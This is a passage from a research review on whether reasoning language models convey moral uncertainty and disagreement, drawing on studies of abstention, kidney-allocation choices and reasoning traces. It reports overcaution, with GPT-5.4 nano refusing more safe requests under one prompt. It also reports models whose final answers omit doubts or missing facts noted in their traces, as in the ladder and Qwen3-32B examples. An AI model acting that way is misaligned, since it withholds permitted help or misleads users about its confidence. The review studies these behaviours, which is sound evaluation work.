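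The most relevant results are for items on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. The table gives the average error in the predicted percentage across five model sizes and five datasets, three of which are for the emotion task.

| Error on divided items, percentage points | Without examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
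| Ordinary model, chain-of-thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Reasoning model | 24.6 | 26.4 |

Chain-of-thought helped ordinary models by 4.9 points without examples but only 0.5 points with them. Reasoning models were 2.6 to 3.5 points worse than ordinary models using chain-of-thought. They were slightly better than ordinary models that didn't reason when given no examples, and slightly worse when given examples.

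This complicates the headline result that reasoning models won only 18% of the comparisons on divided items. A reasoning model seems to have counted as winning only if it beat its ordinary counterpart both when the counterpart used chain-of-thought and when it didn't, which happened in 9 of 50 cases. Reasoning models won about half of the comparisons against direct answers alone. The study therefore supports the claim that short prompted reasoning works better than long trained reasoning more strongly than the claim that long reasoning is worse than none.

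Training is also a possible explanation. Ni and colleagues suspect RLVR, because it rewards single right answers. But four of their five reasoning models are "distilled", meaning they learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output and didn't go through RLVR themselves. When they added "Wait" to make these four models reason for longer, predictions on divided items didn't get significantly better or worse, so length alone doesn't seem to increase the problem.

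The researchers also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's response described how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1's response to an insulting post didn't count "the left" as a protected group, but V3's response mentioned that people on the left might be offended.

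On moral questions, a model that reasons carefully from a principle to a verdict might predict that everyone else would do the same, without accounting for the many people who reject the principle.

However, the tasks are only loosely related to moral judgment. The emotion and chatbot-reply tasks are the least like the footbridge case. Hate speech is the closest, since the guidelines have annotators judge whether a post degrades people or encourages violence, but annotators can disagree about whether a post fits a definition without disagreeing about right and wrong. On hate-speech posts that divided annotators, reasoning models were only 1.5 to 2.1 points worse than ordinary models with chain-of-thought, and slightly better than ordinary models without it.

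Ni and colleagues also measured answer spread by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Without examples, the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model was off by 46.7 points on divided items when it answered directly, about what we would expect if it nearly always gave the same answer. Chain-of-thought reduced the error to 40.3 points, and the reasoning model's error was 38.5. Reasoning models also had smaller errors than direct answers at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the results for the smallest model were mixed. Reasoning therefore probably widened the range of answers here, even though it made the explicit predictions worse than chain-of-thought did.

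### Swapping traces between models

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a reasoning trace from the tendencies of the model that reads it. The study used 4,645 short language puzzles, none of them about morality, each labelled by 100 people. Most involve judging whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short context, and people often disagree because the wording is ambiguous.

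The experiment worked as follows:

1. Seven open reasoning models each wrote a trace for every puzzle.
2. The researchers gave each model's traces to all seven models, which made 49 combinations of trace and reader.
3. They ended the reasoning and read the scores that the reader gave to each option as its next token.
4. They converted these scores into a distribution and compared it with the human one. They measured accuracy (whether the top option matched people's), the similarity of the two distributions (with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence), and whether the options came in the same order.
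5. They calculated how much of the variation in each measure depended on who wrote the trace and how much on who read it.
6. They cut the traces off after each tenth of their length and repeated the measurements.

When models used their own traces, reasoning brought the distribution of their answers closer to the human one in 19 of 21 comparisons. Both exceptions were from ByteDance's Seed model. A closer distribution didn't always mean a better top answer. On one set, Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% while its distribution moved closer to people's.

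In the swaps on the same set, the model that wrote the trace explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, but only 8.7% of the variation in similarity to the human distribution and 13.1% of the variation in how well the order matched. The model that read the trace explained 83.3% and 71.1% of the variation in those last two measures. So the readers took their top answer from the trace but mostly kept their own tendencies about the remaining options.

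The trace influenced the top answer mostly near its end. The first 70% of the trace explained 18% of the variation in accuracy, the first 90% explained 65%, and the full trace explained nearly all of it. The traces typically end by stating the answer, so the readers may have copied it. Chen and colleagues didn't test traces with the conclusion removed, so we can't tell how much the preceding argument mattered.

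The improved match to people is less certain because of how Chen and colleagues turned scores into distributions. Suppose a model's raw scores for three options are 20, 22 and 25. Softmax, the standard conversion, gives probabilities of 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. Chen and colleagues instead divided each score by the total, which gives 30%, 33% and 37%. A model that would almost always choose the third option therefore appears nearly undecided. They repeated the analysis of traces and readers with a version of softmax, but used a setting that also flattens the probabilities. The finding about the order of the options is unaffected, because neither conversion changes the order.

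### Why both results can hold

Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary models using chain-of-thought, while Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models matched people better after reasoning than before. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. A reasoning model could improve as it reasons and still do worse than a related ordinary model that reasons briefly.

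A reasoning trace can also improve the overall match with human opinion while still misrepresenting minority views. Suppose people split 60/30/10 between three answers, and a model's distribution is 30/30/40 before reasoning and 50/20/30 afterwards. The second distribution is closer to people's and has the right top answer. But it still gives the least popular answer more weight than the second most popular one, so it would be a poor guide to what the minority thinks.

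The models also had different tasks in the two studies. In the trace-swapping experiment, they answered the puzzles themselves, while in most of Ni and colleagues' experiments, they predicted other people's answers.

Ni and colleagues use this difference to explain why their results don't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves calibration. If 60% of annotators choose a label and a model gives that label with 100% confidence, a researcher who scores the model against the majority will count it as right and perfectly calibrated. But anyone who read the 100% as a forecast of the annotators' answers would think they all agreed.

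None of these four studies ran a direct test for moral questions, which would mean asking the same model, with reasoning off and with it on, for both its own verdict on a dilemma and the percentage of people who would disagree.

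## Do reasoning models hold back when no answer is agreed?

A model can abstain on a contested question, either by declining to choose or by saying that the question has no single settled answer. In the most direct test of whether reasoning changes how often models abstain, two reasoning models abstained much less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the questions were largely factual and mathematical. On moral dilemmas, most models rarely abstain whether or not they reason at length, and there is little evidence that reasoning makes them more decisive.

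### Abstention after reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. They sorted these into six types:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody knows, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as that George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
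- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on a person's viewpoint, as with the most innovative inventor of our time.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary fact is missing, such as the length of the ladder in a problem about a sliding ladder.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question is unclear, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a tournament without naming the team.

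The benchmark also includes questions that a model should answer, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

Two of the comparisons pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model its developers started from. Two more use Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can compare a model just before and after RLVR.

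| Comparison | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention where appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after RLVR | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after RLVR | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |

Abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points in the top two rows, and the average of these matches the headline figure of a 24% average fall. In relative terms, these reasoning models abstained 30% to 40% less often than the ordinary ones.

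The ladder problem shows how this can happen. The task is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is three metres above the ground, but the problem doesn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its bottom end. s1.1 writes in its trace that the length is missing. It then tries several lengths, works backwards from the multiple-choice options, and picks an option without mentioning the missing length.

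Abstention fell much less after RLVR, by only one or two points on average in both Tülu models. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR reduces abstention, and suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers is the cause, but they sampled responses with a single random seed. RLVR also can't directly explain the 20-point fall for R1-Distill-Llama, because that model learned by imitating the full DeepSeek-R1. It may have abstained less because it copied reasoning traces that nearly always end in an answer.

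Not every reasoning model abstains so much less often. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, and the ordinary model GPT-4o on 69%. But we don't know which ordinary model to compare o1 with, so its abstention rate may have dropped too. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently make them more or less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1 with reasoning limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens on four sets of mathematics and science questions. With more reasoning, accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. o1 abstained on 63% of graduate-level science questions with missing context at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

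### How much of this applies to moral questions?

The average is weak evidence about moral questions. Of the benchmark's 30 question sets and subsets, 12 test for missing context, including all four mathematics and science sets, and only four appear to be subjective. (The paper's list uses the same letter for "subjective" and "stale", so readers have to infer which is meant.) Only one set is about morality. It contains Scherrer and colleagues' easy and ambiguous cases, and a model is supposed to abstain on the ambiguous ones.

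The only model with a separate subjective score in the paper's tables is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. It abstained on 73% of subjective questions, 79% of questions with unknown answers, 69% of those with missing context and 53% of those with false premises. With differences this large, we can't assume that the 24-point fall in abstention for reasoning models applies to subjective questions, where it could be much smaller, or larger.

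A system prompt raised abstention for both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more on answerable questions. The prompt instructed models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and to choose from a list of options only if the question gave enough information. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but the result suggests that some failures to abstain come from how models interpret what the user wants.

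These instructions may not help much with contested moral questions. The footbridge case, for example, is well specified, and more information about the trolley wouldn't settle it. A model could follow the prompt exactly and still give an unqualified verdict.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

A more relevant test gives models a moral choice and an explicit way to avoid making it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many dependents they had. The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human participants and presented each pair to each model 60 times. In one version, a model could choose Patient A, Patient B or "Flip a coin".

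People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the pairs, but the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

Models may have avoided the coin flip because it seems a frivolous way to allocate a kidney. Dickerson and colleagues therefore replaced it with four options: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models rarely chose any of these options.

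Two of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models. The other seven also rarely chose to be undecided, so extended reasoning can't be the main cause of this decisiveness. They chose it so rarely that reasoning could hardly have reduced the rate further.

When the models had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, R1's answers varied more than those of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. R1 departed from its most common choice in 4.4% of responses, compared with 0.8% for V3 and 17.3% for people. Much of R1's variation came from one pair of non-drinkers, a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none. R1 gave the kidney to the older patient in 35% of runs, while V3 always gave it to the younger one.

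R1 didn't report this variation as indecision. The researchers repeated the experiments at two other randomness settings, with ten runs at each. Without the option of flipping a coin, R1 chose the older patient in two of the ten runs at each setting. With that option, it never chose the coin for any pair at either setting. A user who asked once would have received a definite answer, with no way of knowing that another run might favour the other patient.

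The choices may also have been less of a dilemma for the models than for people. In a separate experiment with patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, whatever the other two attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. People usually put age first too, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. If a model ranks patients by one attribute and uses the others only to break ties, its ranking will always favour one patient unless they are the same in every respect.

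People may choose the coin for reasons other than moral uncertainty. Someone can be certain that two patients have equal claims and think that a lottery is the only fair way to choose. Someone else might choose the coin because they don't want to be responsible for a death. People who choose "I need more information" are expressing doubt about the facts. The human figures may combine several motives, so a model that matched them wouldn't necessarily have the same uncertainty as people.

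The models also saw their earlier answers, which may have made them more likely to keep applying the same rule. Without that history, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 chose the coin slightly more often, but only for one or two pairs. Training on human decisions made some models choose the coin more often, though mostly on pairs where the human respondents had picked a patient.

### Recognising ambivalence in someone else

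Abstention on moral dilemmas is hard to score because researchers have to decide when a model ought to be undecided. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *CLASH* by asking about another person's values. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics, and wrote descriptions of how a "Character A" weighs the considerations on each side. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous" when asked whether Character A would find an action acceptable.

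The question is about the character's view, so it has a correct answer even though the dilemma may not. The answer is "Ambiguous" if the character endorses both sides equally, and "Yes" or "No" if the character sees merit in both sides but gives priority to one.

| Ordinary model → thinking model | Character is torn | Character sees both sides but favours one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 38.4% → 24.1% | 92.7% → 95.4% |
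| Qwen2.5-72B → Qwen3-32B | 38.3% → 36.8% | 91.7% → 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.3% → 51.0% | 93.9% → 95.2% |

All these models did badly when the character was torn. GPT-5 did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-3.1, another reasoning model, got 12.5% right. The best model of all, at 62.9%, was Mistral-123B, which doesn't use extended reasoning.

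Lee and colleagues conclude that thinking models generally do worse on ambivalent cases and better on clear-cut ones, with Claude as an exception. The evidence for ambivalent cases comes mostly from GPT-5. The differences for Qwen and Claude are about five and six of the 345 dilemmas, in opposite directions. The models in each row are also separate releases that differ in more than thinking. Because the prompt required every model to reason before answering, the study compares shorter reasoning (143 tokens on average for ordinary models) with longer reasoning (675 tokens).

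Some thinking models considered both sides in their traces but left the doubt out of their final answers. In one dilemma, a character can debit a customer's account without consent, or refuse and see a woman lose her job. In its trace, Qwen3-32B weighed the two values and wrote that the answer may be no, but that the character might see the action as a necessary evil. Its final answer was "No", although the character was torn. Claude 4 Sonnet's final answers matched the tone of its traces more closely.

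Lee and colleagues also compared traces that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones. Earlier research on mathematics and strategy games had linked success to verification (checking one's own steps) and backward chaining (working back from a goal). In CLASH, the successful traces contained less of both than the unsuccessful ones, which more often favoured one side early and stuck to it.

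These findings don't show that checking is harmful, because a confusing description could prompt more checking and also cause more mistakes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's ambiguous posts raise the same problem. The finding about early commitment also follows partly from the test's design, because when the right answer is "Ambiguous", a trace that settles on one side will nearly always count as unsuccessful.

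CLASH also tests whether a model can recognise a character's ambivalence, not whether the model is ambivalent itself. A model might correctly report that Character A is torn and still tell its user that the action is plainly wrong.

### Questions that provably have no answer

Logic questions are a clearer case, because a researcher can prove that the information given doesn't settle the answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tried such questions on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B, an open model. Suppose, for example, that someone prefers apples to pears and plums to figs. We can't tell whether she prefers apples to figs. If we also learn that she prefers pears to plums, it follows that she does.

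The models did much worse on questions without a determinate answer than on matching questions with one, and in several settings they almost never recognised that there was no determinate answer. They often made an assumption that let them answer anyway. When asked to compare two bundles of goods, neither of which was better item by item, they nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They seldom said that they were making an assumption. This resembles the kidney choices that were based on a single attribute.

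Explicitly allowing for uncertainty helped only on some tasks. Adding "if known" to a question, or offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer, made models more likely to recognise some unanswerable questions. On comparisons like the fruit example, the multiple-choice version helped Gemini recognise unanswerable questions but led Claude to choose the uncertain option even when the answer followed from the information given. Without that option, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B also treated answerable questions as undecidable, often stopping their search too soon and declaring that two items couldn't be compared.

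A similar problem arose when Hosseini and colleagues asked models to match people or goods in a way that satisfied everyone's preferences under a given rule. Models that were allowed to report that no solution existed were better at recognising impossible cases, but they also reported failure on cases that had a solution, so a model that abstains more is not necessarily better calibrated. These problems involve no moral uncertainty, but researchers testing moral questions should expect the same trade-off, which is another reason to include easy cases.

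### Refusing, being undecided and acknowledging disagreement

Some models hold back too much, and reasoning models can too. In Himmelreich's experiment, whether o3-mini refused to answer the footbridge question depended heavily on the wording. Rewording the question shouldn't make it much harder morally, so these refusals probably weren't a sign of moral doubt. A rule about sensitive topics could just as easily have caused them.

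A model's answer about the footbridge can sound cautious for three different reasons. The model may **refuse** to take a side, though it may still pick the same side every time an experimenter forces it to choose. It may be **undecided**, answering that both arguments are strong and that it can't tell which is right. Or it may **acknowledge disagreement**, answering that others would decide differently, and may still give a confident verdict of its own.

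The experiments record these answers differently:

| Answer to a contested question | Forced choice of two verdicts | Choice with a coin option | AbstentionBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to take a position | No valid answer | No valid answer | Abstention |
| Is undecided | A verdict, or no valid answer | Coin | Abstention |
| Gives a verdict and acknowledges disagreement | The verdict | The verdict | Probably abstention |
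| Gives a flat verdict | The verdict | The verdict | Not abstention |

A forced choice can hide all three. The undecided model has to pick a side, and the acknowledgement is lost when the experimenter keeps only the verdict. The way researchers handle refusals can also hide them. Samway and colleagues retry when a model refuses, which makes a reluctant model look decisive, while Scherrer and colleagues default to 50%, which makes it look undecided.

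AbstentionBench doesn't force a choice on its open-ended questions, but its score groups different behaviours together. It instructs the judging model to count a response to a subjective question as an abstention if the response says there is no single objective answer, and allows it to count one that presents several perspectives. Direct answers don't count if they neither express uncertainty nor acknowledge that the question is subjective. A verdict that includes a sentence about the other side could therefore count as an abstention.

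A fall in the score therefore doesn't always mean that users learn less. If a reasoning model stopped explaining the disagreement and gave only its verdict, its score would fall and its users would learn less. The score would fall by the same amount if the model replaced bare refusals with flat verdicts, but users would lose no information about the debate, because the refusals gave them none. If the model instead replaced refusals with verdicts that explained the disagreement, users would learn more, and the score might not change.

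## Do models voice more or less doubt when they write at length?

Models don't seem to voice less doubt about moral questions when they write at length. In the most relevant experiment, longer answers contained more hedges and named more unknowns, though largely because the prompts asked for them. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, at least half of each model's answers reached a decision without mentioning anything uncertain.

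### Reasoning without a stated doubt

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave 100 everyday dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and the reasoning model Grok 4.1 Fast. The standard prompt told the models to think step by step and then answer. Another model counted the hedges and named unknowns in each output to produce an **uncertainty score**. Cooper and Velásquez call a score of zero **uncertainty suppression**, because the output commits to an action without expressing any doubt.

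With the standard prompt, 50% to 72% of outputs scored zero, depending on the model. Between 15% and 31% named at most one person or group with a stake in the decision. In one dilemma, a project manager must decide whether to compromise on quality after a crucial team member falls seriously ill. GPT-5.4 nano's answer treated the illness as a fixed constraint, mentioned nobody else who would be affected, and expressed no doubts.

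The researchers then tried a prompt they call **narration-of-thought**, which has the model write five sections in the first person:

1. who is making the decision and what they know
2. who else has a stake in it
3. what each possible action would lead to, at least two steps ahead
4. what remains uncertain about each of these futures
5. what to do, and why

With this prompt, the share of outputs that expressed no doubt fell to between 1% and 24%. In the project manager's case, GPT-5.4 nano now named six parties with a stake, including the sick colleague and the customers, and described its projections as scenarios rather than predictions.

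Cooper and Velásquez report that the outputs also grew five- to sevenfold in length, although Grok's were only about 1.6 times as long. A longer text has more room for hedges, so the extra doubt could come from the length or from the instruction to state it.

### Length or instructions?

To separate the two, Cooper and Velásquez wrote a verbose version of the standard prompt. They capped each model's output at a length that 90% of its narration-of-thought outputs had stayed within. They also adjusted the original comparison statistically for length. They measured the difference in uncertainty scores with Cliff's delta:

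$$\delta = \Pr(X > Y) - \Pr(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ is the score of a randomly chosen narration-of-thought output and $Y$ is the score of a randomly chosen standard output. A delta of 1 means that the narration-of-thought output always scores higher, and a delta of 0 means that neither type tends to score higher.

| Model | Fall in outputs with no stated doubt, standard to narration | Outputs with no stated doubt, verbose prompt | Delta, narration against standard | Delta after adjusting for length |
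| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72 points | 14% | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44 points | 0% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 points | 4% | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 points | 0% | 0.74 | −0.03 |

With the verbose prompt, almost all outputs expressed some doubt. For both Claude models, it did better than narration-of-thought, with which 20% to 25% of their outputs expressed none. This shows that models can state doubts without the five-section format, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning produces them, because the verbose prompt also told models to articulate uncertainty before committing.

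The cap didn't guarantee equal lengths either. Grok wrote more with the verbose prompt than with narration-of-thought, and also voiced more doubt. Cooper and Velásquez say that narration-of-thought still scored much higher on uncertainty than the verbose prompt for three of the four models. Their table shows a large advantage for only two, GPT-5.4 nano (delta 0.93) and Sonnet (0.65). The delta was 0.13 for Haiku and −0.44 for Grok.

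After adjusting for length, the effect of narration-of-thought remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but vanished for the two Anthropic models. Cooper and Velásquez conclude that the Claude models hedge about as often per unit of text with either prompt, so narration-of-thought adds doubt only by adding text.

The adjustment can't really establish this. If every standard answer had 200 words and no hedges, and every narration-of-thought answer had 1,000 words and three hedges, length would predict the number of hedges perfectly. The adjustment would then leave nothing for the prompt to explain, even if the instruction to state uncertainty had produced every hedge.

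Another experiment suggests that the instruction did matter for Sonnet. The researchers removed one section of the narration-of-thought prompt at a time and tested each version on 30 dilemmas. Without the section on uncertainty, Sonnet still had to go through the stakeholders and consequences, but its uncertainty score fell almost to the level of the standard prompt ($\delta = -0.92$). Removing any other section hardly changed the score. So a model can reason about a dilemma in some detail and still say little about what it doesn't know.

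Short answers can also express plenty of doubt. In a later test with GPT-5.4 nano, one prompt included instructions to acknowledge anything uncertain and stay under 450 words. With that prompt, outputs averaged 620 tokens and an uncertainty score of 2.83, compared with 1,440 tokens and a score of 2.97 for narration-of-thought.

The best evidence about reasoning itself comes from comparing two prompts that didn't mention uncertainty. On 30 dilemmas, outputs from Sonnet and Grok had an average uncertainty score of 1.52 with a bare prompt and 2.18 with the standard step-by-step prompt, so asking for reasoning went with more stated doubt. The score for narration-of-thought was 2.93. But there were only about 60 outputs for each prompt, and Grok, a reasoning model, may have reasoned at length with the bare prompt too. Cooper and Velásquez don't report how many outputs expressed no doubt at all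 with the bare prompt, so we can't compare that number with the headline range of 50% to 72%.

That range may not be reliable. When the researchers reran the standard prompt on GPT-5.4 nano a day later, on a smaller set of dilemmas, all of its outputs stated some doubt. They suspect that the model had changed in the meantime. An appendix also gives the model's earlier rate as 50%, which could not have fallen by 72 points. Two judging models gave the same uncertainty score to only 41% of outputs.

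The scores also seem to stop at 3. While the researchers were refining their prompt, 11 of 13 batches of ten outputs averaged exactly 3.00, and none averaged higher. If 3 is the maximum, at most 27% of those standard outputs from Sonnet and Grok scored zero, because their average was 2.18. In the main experiment, the reported figure for the same two models is at least 50%. A different judge scored this smaller sample, which may explain some of the difference.

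### Do hedges written on request express real doubt?

A model that has to fill in a section on uncertainty will usually find something to put there. Those doubts may still be real. The standard prompt asks for an answer, and a model might leave out a relevant doubt because nobody asked for it.

However, hedges help readers only if they distinguish questions that deserve doubt from those that don't. In some of the tests, almost every output with narration-of-thought seems to have reached the top of the scale, so the score could hardly distinguish a close call from an easy one. Cooper and Velásquez also tested only dilemmas, so we don't know whether the prompt would produce as many doubts about an easy case.

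One way to test a stated doubt would be to resolve it. If a model writes that the project manager's decision depends on whether the customers would accept a delay, an experimenter could add that they would and see whether the recommendation changes. If such additions never changed the recommendation, the doubts would have no bearing on it. Cooper and Velásquez didn't run this test.

The uncertainty score also counts doubts about facts. Narration-of-thought prompts models to say what remains uncertain about the projected future, which mostly elicits factual doubts. An output can therefore score high without expressing any moral uncertainty or mentioning people who disagree.

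GPT-5.4 nano's extra caution extended to safe requests. The model refused 23.6% of a set of safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, up from 13.6% with the standard prompt. It also refused more of the dangerous requests. The other three models showed no significant change.

### Balanced discussions and fixed verdicts

A model that expresses more doubt doesn't necessarily give more varied verdicts. Cooper and Velásquez mention that narration-of-thought lowered decision entropy, meaning that a model's decisions on the same dilemma became more uniform, even as its text expressed more uncertainty.

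*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical ethics, shows the same combination in more detail. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which a doctor has to recommend one of two medically reasonable options. Each choice involves a conflict between four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They gave each case to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians, once each.

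To measure how balanced the models' answers were, they checked whether each answer discussed the values on both sides. For one answer, the coverage score is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_1}{n_1} + \frac{m_2}{n_2}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of values that favour each option, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are how many of these the answer mentions. In a case about holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour the hold, while autonomy and justice count against it. An answer that discusses everything except justice scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 0.75$.

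The models usually discussed most of the values on both sides (average coverage was 0.86), but their recommendations hardly varied. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the recommendations was zero, which means that all ten of a model's answers agreed on at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. Models also didn't vary more on the cases that divided physicians more (the average correlation was −0.005).

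When Chandak and colleagues removed the main experiment's requirement to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, so that requirement doesn't explain the consistency. The models also took some account of the values in each case. Rewriting a case so that its values pointed the other way changed 23% of the recommendations made by three models, compared with less than 9% for paraphrases that kept the values the same.

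The study compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of 25 physicians. An individual physician might also give the same recommendation ten times, so the model's consistency isn't a fault in itself. But several of those physicians might have recommended the other option, and a patient who consults only one model may not learn this, even from an answer with high coverage. For example, "We should respect her wishes, but her safety comes first" covers values on both sides without expressing doubt or mentioning that anyone disagrees.

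Chandak and colleagues also measured emphasis, which scores each value by its share of the discussion instead of a simple yes or no. The average was 0.61, and they suggest that models may write more about the values that support their recommendation. The average alone isn't evidence of this, because it combines the two sides. An answer that scores 0.9 for one side and 0.3 for the other averages 0.6, as does one that scores 0.6 for both.

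A debate can also end in agreement without settling the moral question. Cooper and Velásquez had three agents represent the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. A moderator model combined their objections into one proposal, and all three accepted it in 78 of 82 debates. The proposal was a compromise designed to satisfy them, so accepting it didn't mean they agreed on who had been right. Cooper and Velásquez warn that such agreement isn't the same as consent from the people affected. In a later comparison with new dilemmas, agents using the plain step-by-step prompt reached full agreement more often than those using narration-of-thought (63% against 52%).

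Some models acknowledge disagreement without a special prompt. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) discussed five classic dilemmas with models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often stressed that reasonable people can disagree and that different moral frameworks lead to different conclusions. These answers contrast with the unqualified verdicts in Madur's experiment. Neuman and colleagues let the models analyse each dilemma before pressing them to choose, whereas Madur's prompt allowed only two or three sentences of reasoning. This may explain much of the contrast, although the models also differed.

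Even so, the disclaimers rarely stopped the models from choosing when the prompt required it. Six of the eight refused to push the man off the footbridge, Gemini would push him, and Mistral's model declined to choose. Models that had chosen usually defended their choice when challenged. Neuman and colleagues describe these patterns but didn't count how often each disclaimer appeared or vary the length of the reasoning, so we can't tell from their study whether longer reasoning makes disclaimers more common.

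### Doubts that never reach the answer

In Cooper and Velásquez's experiment, the reasoning was part of the output, so a user could read every doubt in it. Reasoning models usually separate the trace from the answer, and a doubt in the trace can be missing from the answer, as happened with Qwen3-32B in Lee and colleagues' study.

*MoReBench* (2025) is one of the few studies that score traces and final answers separately. Moral philosophers and other experts in the field wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. A model then judged which criteria each trace and answer met. The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on half of the dilemmas.

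The final answers did better than the traces on all five. The table gives the average share of criteria they satisfied.

| | Trace | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying considerations | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Weighing considerations | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful guidance | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Avoiding harm | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Models therefore don't generally consider many sides of a dilemma in their reasoning and then leave them out of the answer. Part of the gap between traces and answers comes from closed models, whose providers mostly release summaries of the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries contained 32% of the relevant considerations, while its answers contained 72%. But the pattern also holds for all six open models, whose full traces the researchers could read. Their traces contained 59% of the considerations on average, and their answers 71%.

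The answers were also longer, averaging about 4,900 characters compared with 2,800 for the traces, and a longer text has more chances to meet the criteria. The researchers also calculated a length-corrected score by multiplying the overall score by 1,000 and dividing by the number of characters. This reverses the result, with traces averaging 22.8 and answers 16.2. But the correction penalizes length so heavily that a perfect answer of 5,000 characters would score 20, while Claude Opus 4.1's trace scored 40 by meeting about half of the criteria in 1,272 characters. The corrected scores show that traces make their points in fewer words, but not that they make more points.

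A high score in *MoReBench* also isn't a sign of doubt. As a check, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). This is good in a test of moral reasoning, but it means that a confident verdict can score well if the argument for it covers the relevant considerations. The helpfulness criteria can even penalize hesitation. Claude's traces did poorly on them, and the researchers found that they often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps.

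To measure how much doubt is lost between a reasoning trace and its answer, researchers would need to compare the specific doubts in each. Counting hedging words is a poor substitute, because models express doubt in different ways. For this reason, *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which estimates uncertainty from the hedging and checking in a trace, builds a separate vocabulary for each model. A fixed list of words, such as the one van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, could make one model look more certain than another only because it expresses doubt in words that aren't on the list.

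When a model leaves a doubt out of its answer, the effect depends on what the doubt was about. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who falsified an expense claim to pay for his daughter's medicine. The model writes in its reasoning trace that he might only get a warning, that many people would put mercy before the rules, and that the decision is close, but then answers, "You should report him."

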